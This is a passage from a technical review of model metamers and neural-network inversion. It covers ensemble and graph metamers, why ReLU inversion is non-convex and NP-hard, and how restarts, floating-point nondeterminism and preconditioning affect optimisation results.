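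In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) generated metamers from groups of three or four image classifiers. Their search takes ten steps to match one network, ten to match the next, and so on, for 40,000 steps in total. They matched layers at 20, 50 and 80 per cent of each network's depth. With groups of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, other classifiers identified the late-layer metamers 42 per cent of the time on average, compared with less than 20 per cent in most earlier experiments. This gain came with a loss at early layers, where accuracy was only 48 per cent.

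The result fits Feather and colleagues' explanation, but the metamers were tested on classifiers, not people, and people can classify them differently. Groups of adversarially trained vision transformers produced metamers that looked natural, yet other classifiers often misclassified them. Metamers from groups of standard transformers looked unnatural, and other classifiers also classified them poorly.

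### Metamers for graph networks

Metamers exist for graphs as well as for pictures and sounds. The input to a graph neural network is a set of nodes joined by edges, and each node has a list of features. The network computes a node's activations from its own features and those of its neighbours. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, kept the edges fixed, started from random features with the same mean and spread as the originals, and searched for ones that reproduced the first layer's activations.

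Xu and colleagues tested six kinds of graph network on five datasets. On Cora, a dataset of research papers linked by citations, a standard graph convolutional network assigned 96 per cent of the nodes the same category as before, although the new features had a cosine similarity of only 0.11 to the originals. Metamers from deeper layers resembled the originals even less. Xu and colleagues explain why such different inputs can match with the same dimension-counting argument that applies to image classifiers. Wider hidden layers made the metamers more similar to the originals, which is consistent with this explanation. Residual connections, adversarial training and replacing ReLU with a function that does not set negative values to zero also helped. Of these last three, adversarial training worked most reliably.

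People can't recognise a list of word features at a glance as they can a dog, so cosine similarity was used instead of human judgement. Features that barely resemble the originals can still be useful for the task. Networks that Xu and colleagues retrained on another network's metamers classified the original nodes of PubMed, a similar dataset, with 71 to 78 per cent accuracy, compared with 76 to 78 per cent after ordinary training. The unchanged edges may explain some of this accuracy.

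Xu and colleagues also tried changing the edges while keeping the features fixed. The graphs they found were almost identical to the originals, but only about 80 per cent of the predicted categories agreed. They take this to suggest that metamers of this kind do not exist for the two networks they tested. The failed search is weak evidence for that, because an edge is either present or absent, so gradient descent has to work with an approximation and could miss matches that exist.

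### A search that moves away from the reference

The searches so far optimise only for matching activations, so any difference from the reference is a by-product. The Stretch-and-Squeeze method in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) also optimises for difference. It moves the image as far as possible from a reference image at a chosen layer while keeping one later unit, such as the output for "cup", close to its original activation.

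The method uses a separate network, already trained on natural images, to turn a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture. An evolutionary algorithm proposes 50 such lists, keeps those that do best on the two goals, samples new lists near them and repeats, for up to 500 rounds. Because the method needs only measured responses, not gradients, researchers could in principle use it on living neurons.

When the search maximised distance in pixel space, brightness and contrast changed most. In a middle layer, texture changed, and in a late layer the object's pose or the number of objects. Tausani and colleagues compared these images with metamers made with Feather and colleagues' code from the same 120 photographs. Twelve other classifiers, six of them adversarially trained, had to choose one of 12 categories, so guessing gives 8 per cent. The late-layer results for ResNet50 were:

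| Network that produced the images | Method | Correct, standard judges | Correct, adversarially trained judges | Distance from reference at the late layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Metamer | 31% | 12% | 357 |
| Standard | Stretch-and-Squeeze | 78% | 64% | 858 |
| Adversarially trained | Metamer | 99% | 99% | 8 |
| Adversarially trained | Stretch-and-Squeeze | 72% | 89% | 406 |

For the standard network, Stretch-and-Squeeze found images that were further from the reference than the metamers and easier to recognise. For the adversarially trained network, its images were also further away but harder to recognise. Results from a test with 25 people, who saw only the Stretch-and-Squeeze images, were consistent with this. When the search worked on a late layer, images from the standard network became easier to recognise and images from the adversarially trained network became harder.

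The metamers of the standard network are a weak basis for comparison. They are 357 from their references at that layer, where two different photographs from the same category are on average 385 apart, so they hardly match and would probably fail Feather and colleagues' criteria. Even a perfect match there would not determine the network's answer, because the layer is on one branch of a residual block and a second path carries information around it. The adversarially trained network's metamers are good matches, at a distance of 8 from their references, compared with an average of 239 between photographs from the same category.

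The images a search returns depend heavily on how it searches. A metamer search starts from noise and stops at a close match, which need not be typical of the others. Stretch-and-Squeeze looks for images as far as possible from the reference that still roughly preserve a unit's activation. The experiment cannot show that giving up gradients made the images more recognisable, because three other things also changed. The search preserved one unit instead of a whole layer, rewarded distance, and used an image generator that favours natural pictures. Tausani and colleagues note that their images lack the fine high-frequency patterns usual for standard networks, and they attribute this to the generator. The search also does not keep the unit's activation perfectly constant, and in one test on the adversarially trained network it ended on average 34 per cent below the reference.

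### Earlier results on matching activations

Images that look different to a person can produce similar activations in a network. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (2016), Sabour, Cao and colleagues started with a photograph, rather than the noise often used to build metamers, and changed it until its activations were close to those of a quite different photograph. They limited how much any pixel could change, so the image still looked like the first photograph to a person. Researchers call such images feature adversaries.

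If a layer is ill-conditioned, an input can nearly match the reference's activations while being far from the reference. In a layer that multiplies the first coordinate of its input by 10 and the second by 0.01, the reference (0.05, 3) has activations (0.5, 0.03). Moving the input from (0, 0) to (0.05, 0) gives activations (0.5, 0). This reduces the normalised squared error to about 0.004, although the input is still 3 away from the reference.

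In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) studied the opposite failure, excessive invariance, in which a classifier's activations stay the same when the content that should determine the category changes. They showed that they could change the category-specific content of almost any ImageNet image without changing the activations they examined. They attributed part of the problem to the standard training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to name the category but not for using all of it.

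A follow-up by Jacobsen and colleagues in the same year found that training a classifier to resist small perturbations can make it more vulnerable to meaningful changes that leave its answer the same. Feather and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks had more recognisable metamers. These results could both hold, because a network could do better on the typical match and still do worse on the worst one. Jacobsen and colleagues deliberately searched for changes that would alter the category for a person, while Feather and colleagues only matched activations from a noise start and did not push the result to look different.

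### Real invariances or behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Feather and colleagues interpret late-stage metamers as evidence that networks have real invariances that people do not share. The network produces almost the same activations for the noise-like image and the photograph, a match the researchers checked directly. Changing the network also changed the outcome, which would be hard to explain if the images were only an artefact of the search. This is a serious failure for a proposed model of human vision, because a person would not recognise the noise-like image as a bear. Passing the test would show much less, since a network that simply copied its input would also pass, as its only metamers would be copies of the photograph.

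One objection is that people might have private invariances too, which nobody can see because nobody can run gradient descent on a brain. Feather and colleagues reply that several changes to training and architecture reduced the networks' peculiar invariances, so a system that recognises objects need not have them. In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) measured people's metamers more directly. They alter a photograph along directions taken from the layers of an adversarially trained ResNet50 and use each participant's answers to adjust the size of the change until it is barely noticeable. People were less sensitive to changes based on the network's early layers than to changes based on its late ones, which Kamao and colleagues take to suggest that the network matches human vision less well in early processing. This seems to conflict with the finding that early-stage metamers are the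 easiest to recognise, but the two experiments measure different things, since people can notice that an image has changed and still recognise what it shows.

Another reading is that metamers show how a network behaves on inputs unlike its training data. Training constrains the network only on images like those in the training set, and many different functions fit those images equally well. Feather and colleagues accept that it is unsurprising for two such functions to agree on photographs and differ on noise. The same kinds of network often match human judgements closely on natural images and sounds. But a general weakness on unusual images does not explain the results, because networks that performed better on distorted photographs, line drawings and silhouettes did not have more recognisable metamers (correlations of −0.16 and −0.17 on two benchmarks).

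Both readings can be right, because they concern different claims. A metamer that looks like noise proves that the layer's activations do not single out the photograph among all possible images. This matters to anyone who inverts activations or relies on the network to reject strange inputs. The metamer does not prove that the layer has lost the information that a photograph shows a bear, because without that information the network could not classify the photograph.

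A search can show which ordinary images a layer confuses only if it stays among ordinary images. Stretch-and-Squeeze partly does this by using a generator, which makes the standard network's late-layer images much easier to recognise. We would expect this if many of the strangest matches lie outside the range of natural images, but the generator also makes it hard to produce images that look like noise.

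## Why the search is non-convex

Feather and colleagues had difficulty matching layers that end in a ReLU, and had to alter the ReLU's gradient before their searches worked. Inactive units are one reason a search can stop before reaching a match, even when an exact match exists.

### Quadratic pieces that do not join into a bowl

If the on/off state of every ReLU unit is fixed, the network is a linear map plus a constant, so for all inputs that share an on/off pattern s,

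Φ(x) = Aₛx + cₛ

These regions of shared patterns divide the input space into convex polytopes (*ReLU Networks as Random Functions*, 2025). Inside one region, the squared activation error is ‖Aₛx + cₛ − Φ₀‖², a quadratic that curves upwards or stays flat in every direction. The error is therefore convex within each region (*Piecewise convexity of artificial neural networks*, 2016).

Neighbouring pieces of the loss meet at the same height, but the loss is convex only if its slope also never falls along any straight line. For a unit with sum u and target 1, the output is 0 while u is negative, so the loss is 1 and its slope is 0. When u passes zero, the loss becomes (u − 1)² and the slope drops to −2. A unit with target 0 has a convex loss, ReLU(u)². In a search that matches the first layer, all the non-convexity therefore comes from units that were active for the reference image.

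### A search that stalls although the answer is unique

The layer Φ(x) = (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)) determines its input exactly. With the target (1, 0), the only match is x = 1, and the loss is

(x − 1)² for x ≥ 0

1 + x² for x < 0

When x is negative, the first unit is off and adds a constant 1 to the loss, while the second outputs −x when it should output 0. The loss is 1.25 at x = −0.5 and 0.25 at x = 0.5. At the midpoint, x = 0, the loss is 1, which is above their average of 0.75, so the loss is not convex.

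For negative x the slope is 2x, so a step of size η multiplies x by 1 − 2η. Starting from −1 with η = 0.1, the search moves to −0.8, then −0.64, then −0.512. After 50 steps x is about −0.00001 and the loss is about 1. For any step size below 1/2 the multiplier stays positive, so x never crosses zero and never reaches 1. The loss starts to fall as soon as x is positive, so 0 is not a local minimum. The search still stalls there because it uses only the slope at the current x, and for negative x that slope comes entirely from the second unit, whose error vanishes at 0.

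Small changes to the search fix this. A step size of 0.6 takes x from −1 to 0.2, and it then converges to 1. With a step size of 0.1 and momentum of 0.9, x crosses zero on the fourth step and also settles at 1. Feather and colleagues' altered gradient works too, because it lets the first unit's error reach the input while the unit is off. This makes the slope −4 at −1 and −2 just left of zero, so the search continues past zero.

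A network that computes |x|, with target 1, has the loss (|x| − 1)², which is also non-convex because it is zero at x = −1 and x = 1 but 1 at their midpoint, x = 0. With small steps, the search still reaches a perfect match from every start except 0, and the sign of the start decides which one. The match may not be the original input, so the resulting picture is not a reliable record of it.

### Flat regions and true local minima

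In a single ReLU layer with a target that some input x* produces exactly, gradient descent can stall but it never heads the wrong way. Let an active unit i have the sum uᵢ at the current input, the sum uᵢ* at x*, and the target yᵢ. Its contribution to the slope, measured along the line from x* to the current input, is

2(uᵢ − yᵢ)(uᵢ − uᵢ*)

If the unit is active at x*, then yᵢ = uᵢ* and the product is a square. If it is inactive there, yᵢ is 0 and both factors are positive. No unit contributes a negative amount, so either the gradient is zero or a small enough gradient-descent step moves the input closer to x*.

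A second layer can create real traps, because it can subtract one unit from another. For example, a network with one input and three hidden units can compute

Φ(x) = ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − 1) + 2ReLU(x − 2)

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Φ(x) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Loss for target 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Only x = 4 gives the target. Below 0 the loss is flat, so a search that starts there never moves. A search that starts between 0 and 2 ends at x = 1, where the loss is 1 and any small move raises it. Only a search that starts above 2 reaches x = 4.

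The search is less likely to succeed with more inputs. Suppose a network applies this function separately to each of k inputs, and the search draws each starting value at random between 0 and 4. Every input has to start above 2, which happens with probability 1/2ᵏ, or about one in a million for 20 inputs. This problem is still easy to solve, because each input can be optimised separately. The difficult cases are networks whose inputs constrain one another.

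### Matching as a logic puzzle

The linear program that finds a match for one ReLU layer runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. No polynomial-time method is known for the four-layer case, which Lei and colleagues proved NP-complete. Proposed solutions to an NP-complete problem are quick to check, and a polynomial-time method for finding solutions to one such problem would give a polynomial-time method for all of them.

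Their proof turns a standard NP-complete problem, 3SAT, into a network. A 3SAT puzzle has n variables that can be true or false and a list of clauses, such as "a or b or not c". The question is whether some assignment satisfies every clause. Lei and colleagues code true as 1 and false as −1 and give each clause one hidden unit. For the example clause, the unit is

ReLU(−a − b + c − 2)

The clause is violated only when a and b are false and c is true, which makes the sum 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1. Any other assignment gives a sum of −1 or less, so the unit outputs 0. The second layer adds up the outputs of the clause units, and the target is 0. An input that produces the target exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so deciding whether such an input exists is NP-complete for two-layer networks with inputs of ±1.

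With real inputs, setting every variable to 0 would switch off every clause unit without giving a valid truth assignment. To prevent this, Lei and colleagues add two layers that clip each input to the range from −1 to 1, and a second output that sums the absolute values of the clipped inputs. The target for that output is n, the number of variables, which it reaches only if every clipped input is 1 or −1. The problem is therefore NP-complete for four-layer networks with real inputs.

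Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, showed that one hidden layer and one output are enough if each input must lie between 0 and 1, as pixel values do. Their output is

Σ|xᵢ − ½| − Σ ReLU(1 − tⱼ)

where tⱼ is the number of true items in clause j. The target is n/2. The first sum reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1, and the second takes something away for every violated clause.

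Sälzer and Lange also repaired earlier proofs that such problems are in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. The obvious solution to check is the matching input, but the earlier proofs had not shown that it can always be written with a manageable number of digits. Checking a pattern of on and off ReLU units avoids this gap, because a linear program can determine whether any input with that pattern matches. The problem can therefore be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU units has a fixed limit, so the difficulty lies in choosing among the patterns.

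*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problem is NP-complete even for deep networks that take a single number between 0 and 1 and have only four units per layer. The proof encodes a 3SAT assignment as that number in base 4, using the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. For example, true, false, true becomes 1/4 + 3/16 + 1/64, or about 0.453. The layers then extract the digits one at a time. A continuous function can't extract the digits of every number, because digits change abruptly as the number varies, so part of the network computes an error that is zero only close to valid codes. The problem is easy with one unit per layer and remains open for two or three.

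These theorems concern whether a match exists. An inversion takes its target from a real image, so it has at least one match, but knowing this doesn't make the search easy in general. A method that always found an existing match in polynomial time could also solve 3SAT in polynomial time. One would run it on the 3SAT puzzle's network for the allotted time and check whether the input it returned matched.

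Questions about uniqueness can also be computationally hard. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that deciding whether a single ReLU layer is injective is coNP-complete, which settles a question Puthawala and colleagues had left open. Counterexamples to a coNP-complete problem are quick to check, and here a counterexample is two different inputs with the same activations. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) proved that deciding "inversion resistance", a security property formulated with model-inversion attacks in mind, is also coNP-complete.

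### How close a match has to be

No practical search needs an exact match, so hardness results for approximate matches matter more. *MixCon* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes inputs that are close to a true solution from inputs whose activations are close to the target. In the networks used in its proof, activations change by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the input, so an input close enough to a solution also has activations close to the target. It is therefore enough to prove that close activations are hard to find. The paper shows that for networks with one hidden ReLU layer, a linear output layer and inputs between −1 and 1, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error below some fixed constant. The result assumes that randomised algorithms cannot solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time, and it holds even when some input matches the target exactly.

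The constant is very small. The proof allows a typical error per activation of 1/(60B), where B is the largest number of clauses a variable may appear in, and it requires B to be at least 10 million. Since nearly all the targets in the construction are 1, this corresponds to a normalised squared error of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Mahendran and Vedaldi's inversions of AlexNet had errors of 0.1 to 0.2. The theorem therefore does not rule out a fast algorithm that brings every network's error down to one part in a billion, although no such algorithm is known.

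Approximating a network's maximum activation can be NP-hard even when the allowed error is large enough to matter in practice. Wurm describes a network with two hidden layers that counts the satisfied clauses of a 3-SAT formula when its inputs are 0 or 1. Rounding any other input to 0s and 1s never lowers the output, so the maximum activation is the largest number of clauses that any assignment can satisfy. Li and colleagues use a theorem by Håstad that it is NP-hard to tell a fully satisfiable formula from one in which barely more than 7/8 of the clauses can be satisfied. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee noticeably more than 7/8 of the maximum activation for every network.

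Duman Keles and Hegde (2023), in *On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models*, estimate how long the search must take in the worst case. They rely on the strong exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture that no method solves puzzles with long enough clauses substantially faster than trying all 2ⁿ assignments. If it holds, exactly inverting a four-layer network with n real inputs takes about 2ⁿ steps, so each additional input roughly doubles the time. They prove the same bound for approximate matches when the distance is the sum of absolute errors. For squared errors, their bound is weaker but still exponential, and it relies on a milder conjecture.

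In the approximate version, where the match may be slightly off, the layers that force inputs to be 0 or 1 only force them to be near 0 or 1. Two more layers round them to 0 or 1. The first turns a value v into u = ReLU(½ − v), and the second turns u into ReLU(1 − 4u). Any v from 0 to ¼ ends at 0. Any v from ¾ to 1 ends at exactly 1 if the tolerance is handled as in the proof, because ½ − v is negative, so u is 0.

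In these approximate problems, the target generally cannot be reached exactly, and the question is whether the smallest possible distance is below a given threshold. This is more like searching only the outputs of an image generator, which may be unable to produce the reference photograph, than like ordinary inversion, where the smallest distance is zero.

### Random networks that expand

Random weights can make inversion easy. If a layer has Gaussian weights and 2.1 times as many units as input dimensions, its activations almost always determine an input chosen independently of those weights. Lei and colleagues show that if every layer expands this much, solving linear equations layer by layer from the output back recovers the input with high probability.

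*Global Guarantees for Enforcing Deep Generative Priors by Empirical Risk* (Hand and Voroninski, 2017) analyses the squared loss that gradient descent minimises when it is used to recover a network's input from its output. The network has Gaussian weights and no biases, and each layer must be larger than the previous one by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the previous layer's size. With high probability, the loss then has a downhill direction everywhere except close to two points, the true input x₀ and a negative multiple of it, −ρx₀. Zero is a local maximum, so every direction from it leads downhill.

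The proof depends on the weights being spread evenly in all directions, so that the network has a predictable effect on any two inputs. For example, two opposite inputs activate complementary sets of units in the first layer, so their activations are at right angles. A second random layer reduces the angle to about 71 degrees, and deeper layers reduce it further. Because the outputs of opposite inputs partly overlap, one length of the opposite input fits the target better than any other. For two layers, Hand and Voroninski's formula gives this length as ρ = 1/π, or about 0.32. The normalised squared error at that point is 1 − 1/π², about 0.90, so a search that stopped there would be easy to recognise as a failure. As the number of layers grows, ρ approaches 1.

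*Constant-Expansion Suffices for Compressed Sensing with Generative Priors* (2020) later weakened the conditions, showing that this kind of guarantee needs only a constant factor of expansion. *Theoretical Perspectives on Deep Learning Methods in Inverse Problems* (2022), a survey, describes an algorithm that uses the shape of this landscape and provably converges. *Invertibility of Convolutional Generative Networks from Partial Measurements* (Ma, Ayaz and Karaman, 2018) proves a similar theorem for two-layer convolutional generators with random filters, including when only some output pixels are known. The theorem does not establish whether the negative multiple is a local minimum or a saddle point, but none of the paper's searches ended there.

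Gradient descent can fail to recover an input even when the network's equations can be solved for it. Lei and colleagues compared gradient descent with their linear programs on random networks with 250 hidden units and 600 outputs. With few inputs, both methods always recovered the input. With 60 or more inputs, gradient descent failed in every one of 200 runs, while the linear programs kept succeeding up to 109 inputs. At 60 inputs, the first layer still has more than four times as many units as inputs.

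The evidence on trained generators is mixed. Lei and colleagues trained a small fully connected generator of handwritten digits, with layers of 20, 60 and 784 units. Gradient descent usually got stuck in a local minimum, while their linear programs recovered the input most of the time. Ma and colleagues report that gradient descent succeeded on convolutional generators trained on real images, and that the filter weights of a trained four-layer network roughly followed a Gaussian distribution. The two teams used different architectures. The random-weight proofs also assume that the weights are independent, which the distribution of individual weights does not show.

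*When and How Can Deep Generative Models be Inverted?* (2020) drops the randomness assumption and instead requires, among other conditions, that each layer have more active units than the total number of units in the preceding layer. *Surfing* (2019) finds the best input for the network's random initial weights, where the landscape is favourable, then tracks that optimum as the weights change during training.

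### Trained encoders

The guarantees for random networks apply to generators, which turn a short code into a large image, while a classifier mostly does the reverse. AlexNet's first layer expands its input less than twofold, and its last layer has far fewer units than the input. Its weights are trained, and it uses biases, convolutions and max pooling, which Hand and Voroninski list as open extensions of their theorem. AlexNet therefore does not meet the theorem's assumptions, and the conclusion also fails for it because its deep layers do not determine the image.

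But contraction can make it easier to find some match. Inside a region with a fixed on/off pattern, the gradient of the squared activation error is

2Jᵀ(Φ(x) − Φ₀)

where J is the Jacobian. If the rows of J are linearly independent, this is zero only when Φ(x) = Φ₀. In other words, if small changes to the input can move the activations in every direction, the search can't come to rest inside the region without a perfect match. J can have independent rows only if the layer has no more outputs than the input has numbers, which is true of deep layers in a classifier and false for an expanding generator.

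This explains why matching may be easier than recovery, but it is not a guarantee. An inactive unit has a row of zeros in J, so its error contributes nothing to the gradient. The search can also stall at a boundary between regions, as it did when it crept towards zero in the toy example, or become very slow where J has tiny singular values. Altering the ReLU's gradient, as Feather and colleagues did, removes only the zero rows that come from the layer being matched.

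In practice, searches on trained classifiers often get close to the target activations, as Mahendran and Vedaldi's inversions and Feather and colleagues' metamers did. This is consistent with the hardness theorems, which show that no fast method works for every network and target, if the conjectures behind them hold. Their proofs use networks built to encode logic puzzles. Image classifiers are not designed to do that, so the theorems do not settle how hard they are to invert.

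A large remaining error in inversion shows that the search or the prior fell short, because the best possible loss is known. Activation maximisation has no known best value for comparison, so a poor local maximum can go unnoticed.

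## What the starting point and the optimiser change in practice

A common check on a search is to repeat it from several random starts. The final losses should be compared before the inputs. If the losses differ, the runs with the higher loss failed to reach a loss that another run reached, so anything odd in their inputs may come from the search. If the losses are equal but the inputs differ, several inputs fit the target equally well, and the differences between them are evidence about the layer.

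The toy networks from the previous section give an example of each case. In the table, h(x) stands for ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − 1) + 2ReLU(x − 2).

| Network | Target | Starts | Ends | Final losses | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| absolute value of x | 1 | −2 and 2 | −1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | Real ambiguity |
| h(x) | 2 | 0.5 and 3 | 1 and 4 | 1 and 0 | First run failed |
| h(absolute value of x) | 2 | −0.5 and 0.5 | −1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | Both runs failed |

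In the last row, the losses are equal and the inputs differ, but neither input matches, since only −4 and 4 do. In an inversion, the researcher would notice the failure because the loss should reach zero. In activation maximisation, two runs stuck at the same activation look like two equally good answers.

More restarts reduce this risk, but slowly. If one start in ten leads to the best result, five random starts all miss it 59 per cent of the time, and 24 all miss it 8 per cent of the time. When the objective includes a prior, the value to compare across runs is the whole objective, since a run can have a larger activation error simply because it found an image that the prior favours.

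### Twenty-four starts for each photograph

In 2016, Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted AlexNet's activations for each of 24 photographs from 24 random starts and calculated the standard deviation of the activation error across the starts. Averaged over the photographs, it was about 0.02 or less at every setting except C = 1, their strongest prior. The errors themselves were between 0.1 and 0.2 when C was large enough, so the different starts worked nearly equally well.

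The exception matters because they chose C = 1 for AlexNet's deepest layers, where the pictures look strangest. For those layers they relied on a second check, classification consistency, which is the share of reconstructions that the network puts in the same class as the original photograph. With a suitable C for each layer, this share stayed above 80 per cent in most cases, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing among 1,000 classes. The mismatch in the activations was therefore usually too small to change the predicted class, although many quite different activations lead to the same class.

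An error of 0.1 is also not a close match, since the activations still differ from the target by about 32 per cent of the target's length. At an error of 0.2, they differ by about 45 per cent. Two restarts can be equally far from the target but further from each other. With a target of (4, 3), the activations (4, 4.5) and (4, 1.5) both have an error of 0.09, but the error between them, on the same scale, is 0.36. Comparing the restarts' activations with each other would be a stricter test of whether the layer treats the two pictures as the same.

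Restarts can also all end with a large error because of the function being inverted. Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted HOG, a hand-designed image description that records the directions of edges in small cells of the image. The usual version puts each edge entirely into one of 18 direction bins, and the average error was 37 per cent. When they changed HOG to divide each edge between neighbouring bins, the error fell to about 12 per cent. A likely reason is that turning an edge slightly within a bin does not change the usual version's output, so the gradient does not indicate which way to turn it.

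Changing the optimiser made less difference. Mahendran and Vedaldi tried L-BFGS, which uses recent gradients to estimate how the objective curves, in preliminary inversion experiments and found no significant benefit. They did find it better than gradient descent for generating textures.

### One photograph, different layers

Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted a photograph of a red fox from the layers of three classifiers: AlexNet, the similar but wider VGG-M, and the much deeper VGG-VD-16. The reconstructions again ranged from near-copies in the first few layers to rearranged parts in the 4,096-unit layers. Those from the convolutional layers in between kept the details of this particular fox but grew blurrier with depth. The researchers were surprised that even AlexNet's last layer, whose 1,000 units are meant to predict categories, seemed to keep some details of the individual photograph.

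The amount of image detail preserved did not depend on depth alone. Reconstructions from the last three convolutional layers of VGG-VD-16 resembled those from the last convolutional layer of the other two networks, although VGG-VD-16 has about three times as many intermediate layers. It also preserved fine details such as the fox's nose and eyes better.

To see what the deeper network ignores, they made four reconstructions each of three images from three of its layers. In the reconstructions from a late convolutional layer, a spoonbill (a wading bird) appeared in slightly different poses, with its legs arranged differently. An abstract painting kept its overall texture, but the corners, edges and colours were in different places each time. From a 4,096-unit layer, the search produced several copies of the bird or its parts at various positions and sizes. A monkey's eye came out about 20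 per cent larger than in the original, and the patches of the painting about 70 per cent larger.

If reconstructions from different starting points reached equal losses, the differences between them would be evidence of what the layer ignores. This reading is better supported for the convolutional layers than for the 4,096-unit ones, where the strong prior made the errors vary more between starts. Features that every restart shares may not come from the photograph. Some reconstructions from the last layers had large green regions, which Mahendran and Vedaldi attribute to the networks. Their prior is unlikely to be the cause because it treats all colours alike.

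### Restarts without a known best value

Bladon and Bent maximised the predicted response of seven brain regions in TRIBE v2, a model that predicts brain activity from video. They ran five restarts of 3,000 steps for each region. For each region, all five restarts produced the same general type of picture, such as streaks for a motion-sensitive region or face-like features for a face-selective one, and only the arrangement varied.

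For the face region, the restart with the strongest predicted response was not clearly the most face-like, so Bladon and Bent advise looking through several restarts to choose a representative picture. This is reasonable for an illustration, but it weakens the picture as evidence. They wanted to know whether the model had learned that this region responds to faces, and picking the most face-like result favours the answer they expected. In their published grid of results, they also replaced one of the five face pictures with the clearest face their method had produced.

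The search maximised the target region's response minus the average response elsewhere, with a small penalty on the image, but the restarts were ranked by the target region's response alone. The top-ranked restart may therefore not be the one that did best on the objective.

Agreement between restarts did not make a picture easy to interpret. Of the seven regions, the scene-selective one gave the most consistent results, with straight parallel lines in every run. Bladon and Bent were least comfortable interpreting that region, because the lines do not look like scenes.

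Repeating a run with the same start can also give a different picture. In his doctoral thesis, *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, Carloni (2025) maximised the outputs of classifiers trained on photographs. Six runs from the same noise image, with the same settings and a fixed random seed, gave similar but visibly different images. Bladon and Bent saw the same thing and trace it to half-precision arithmetic on graphics processors. Numbers in this format have about three significant digits, so rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Adding 1 to 2,048 twice gives 2,048, but adding the two 1s together first gives 2,050. The processor adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary, so the gradient can differ slightly from run to run.

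A tiny difference can change the result if the search is near a boundary between two valleys. In the first toy network in the table, starts of 0.001 and −0.001 end at 1 and −1. Carloni treats this variation as useful because the pictures show several facets of what a unit responds to. Variation between runs from the same start is also a baseline for judging restarts, since if it is as large as the variation between runs from different starts, the difference cannot be attributed to the starting point.

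Carloni then enlarged the image to about three and a half times its usual width and height and ran 10,000 steps instead of 2,000. The picture for the "lemon" output contained whole lemons, close-ups and cut slices side by side on a grey background. At the usual size, the loss had already levelled off by 2,000 steps, so someone looking only at the loss curve would have seen little reason to continue.

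Starting from random noise is one of several ways to get varied results. *Feature Visualization* describes earlier work that started from different real photographs so that each search would begin near a different kind of image, with limited success. The article's own method optimises several images at once and adds a reward for differences between them. For one unit, this produced cats, foxes and cars. The reward can also create unrelated details, such as stray eyes, because it pushes the images apart even if the unit responds to only one kind of image.

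### Preconditioning

Optimisers can also change the coordinates in which they take their steps, a technique called preconditioning. Suppose the image x is written as x = Mz, where M is an invertible matrix, and the search adjusts z. If g is the gradient with respect to x, the gradient with respect to z is Mᵀg. A step of size η against it moves the image by

−ηMMᵀg

instead of −ηg. The lowest points of the objective are the same images as before, because M only relabels them, but the search takes a different route.

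For an image of two neighbouring pixels, M can split the image into a part where both pixels change together and a part where they change in opposite directions. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so M stretches the shared part by a factor of 3 and leaves the other part alone. This gives

MMᵀ = [5 4; 4 5]

where the semicolon separates the rows. If the gradient is (1, 0), ordinary descent changes only the first pixel. Preconditioned descent moves the two pixels in the ratio 5 to 4, so the second nearly keeps up with the first.

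*Feature Visualization* describes the whole image as a sum of waves (the Fourier basis), from broad ones that shade the whole picture to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. Broad waves are much stronger than fine ones in photographs, so the method rescales the waves so that each has the same typical strength. It also recombines the red, green and blue values so that they no longer tend to rise and fall together. A step of ordinary size then changes the broad structure of the image far more than its fine detail. The resulting pictures looked much better and developed faster, although according to the article a fully fair comparison is hard because the settings interact.

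The gradient needs this treatment partly because classifiers have layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring values. These layers give some pixels larger gradients than others, in a checkerboard pattern, and ordinary descent copies that pattern into the image. If the search instead measures distance by the largest change to any pixel, taking the steepest step produces even more fine detail than ordinary descent.

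The article leaves open whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also influences which result it reaches. Ordinary descent keeps improving as the number of steps grows exponentially, so it might eventually reach the same result. But preconditioning still seemed to reduce fine patterns when every other means of suppressing them was turned off.

When many inputs match the target exactly, preconditioning can change which one the search finds, even if the search runs to convergence. For the toy unit 2x₁ + x₂ with target 5, ordinary descent from (0, 0) moves along (2, 1) and ends at (2, 1). With the matrix above, the search moves along (14, 13) and ends at about (1.71, 1.59). Both inputs match exactly, but the second has nearly equal values, as neighbouring pixels in a photograph would. The choice of coordinates can therefore favour smooth images without a penalty in the objective.

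Restricting the image differs in that it removes some answers altogether. Bladon and Bent optimised a coarse 64 × 64 grid of waves in greyscale. A colour version reached almost the same predicted response for the face region (0.343 against 0.339) but added fine, tinted texture over the face. When they began at low resolution and enlarged the image in stages, the face region's response rose from 3.6 to 13.3 times the average of the other regions. They suggest that the search settles the broad layout before it can use fine texture to raise the response. The staged version was not clearly better in greyscale.

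### Learning an easier landscape

Preconditioning uses a fixed change of coordinates. A network can also learn one. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Landscape Learning for Neural Network Inversion*, train a small network θ that turns a new variable z into the input x, and then search over z. They first run gradient descent for many different targets, normally starting from z = 0 each time, and collect the points it visits. Then they train θ to lower the loss at all of those points, and repeat. Written out, θ minimises

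Σₜ L(F(θ(zₜ)), y)

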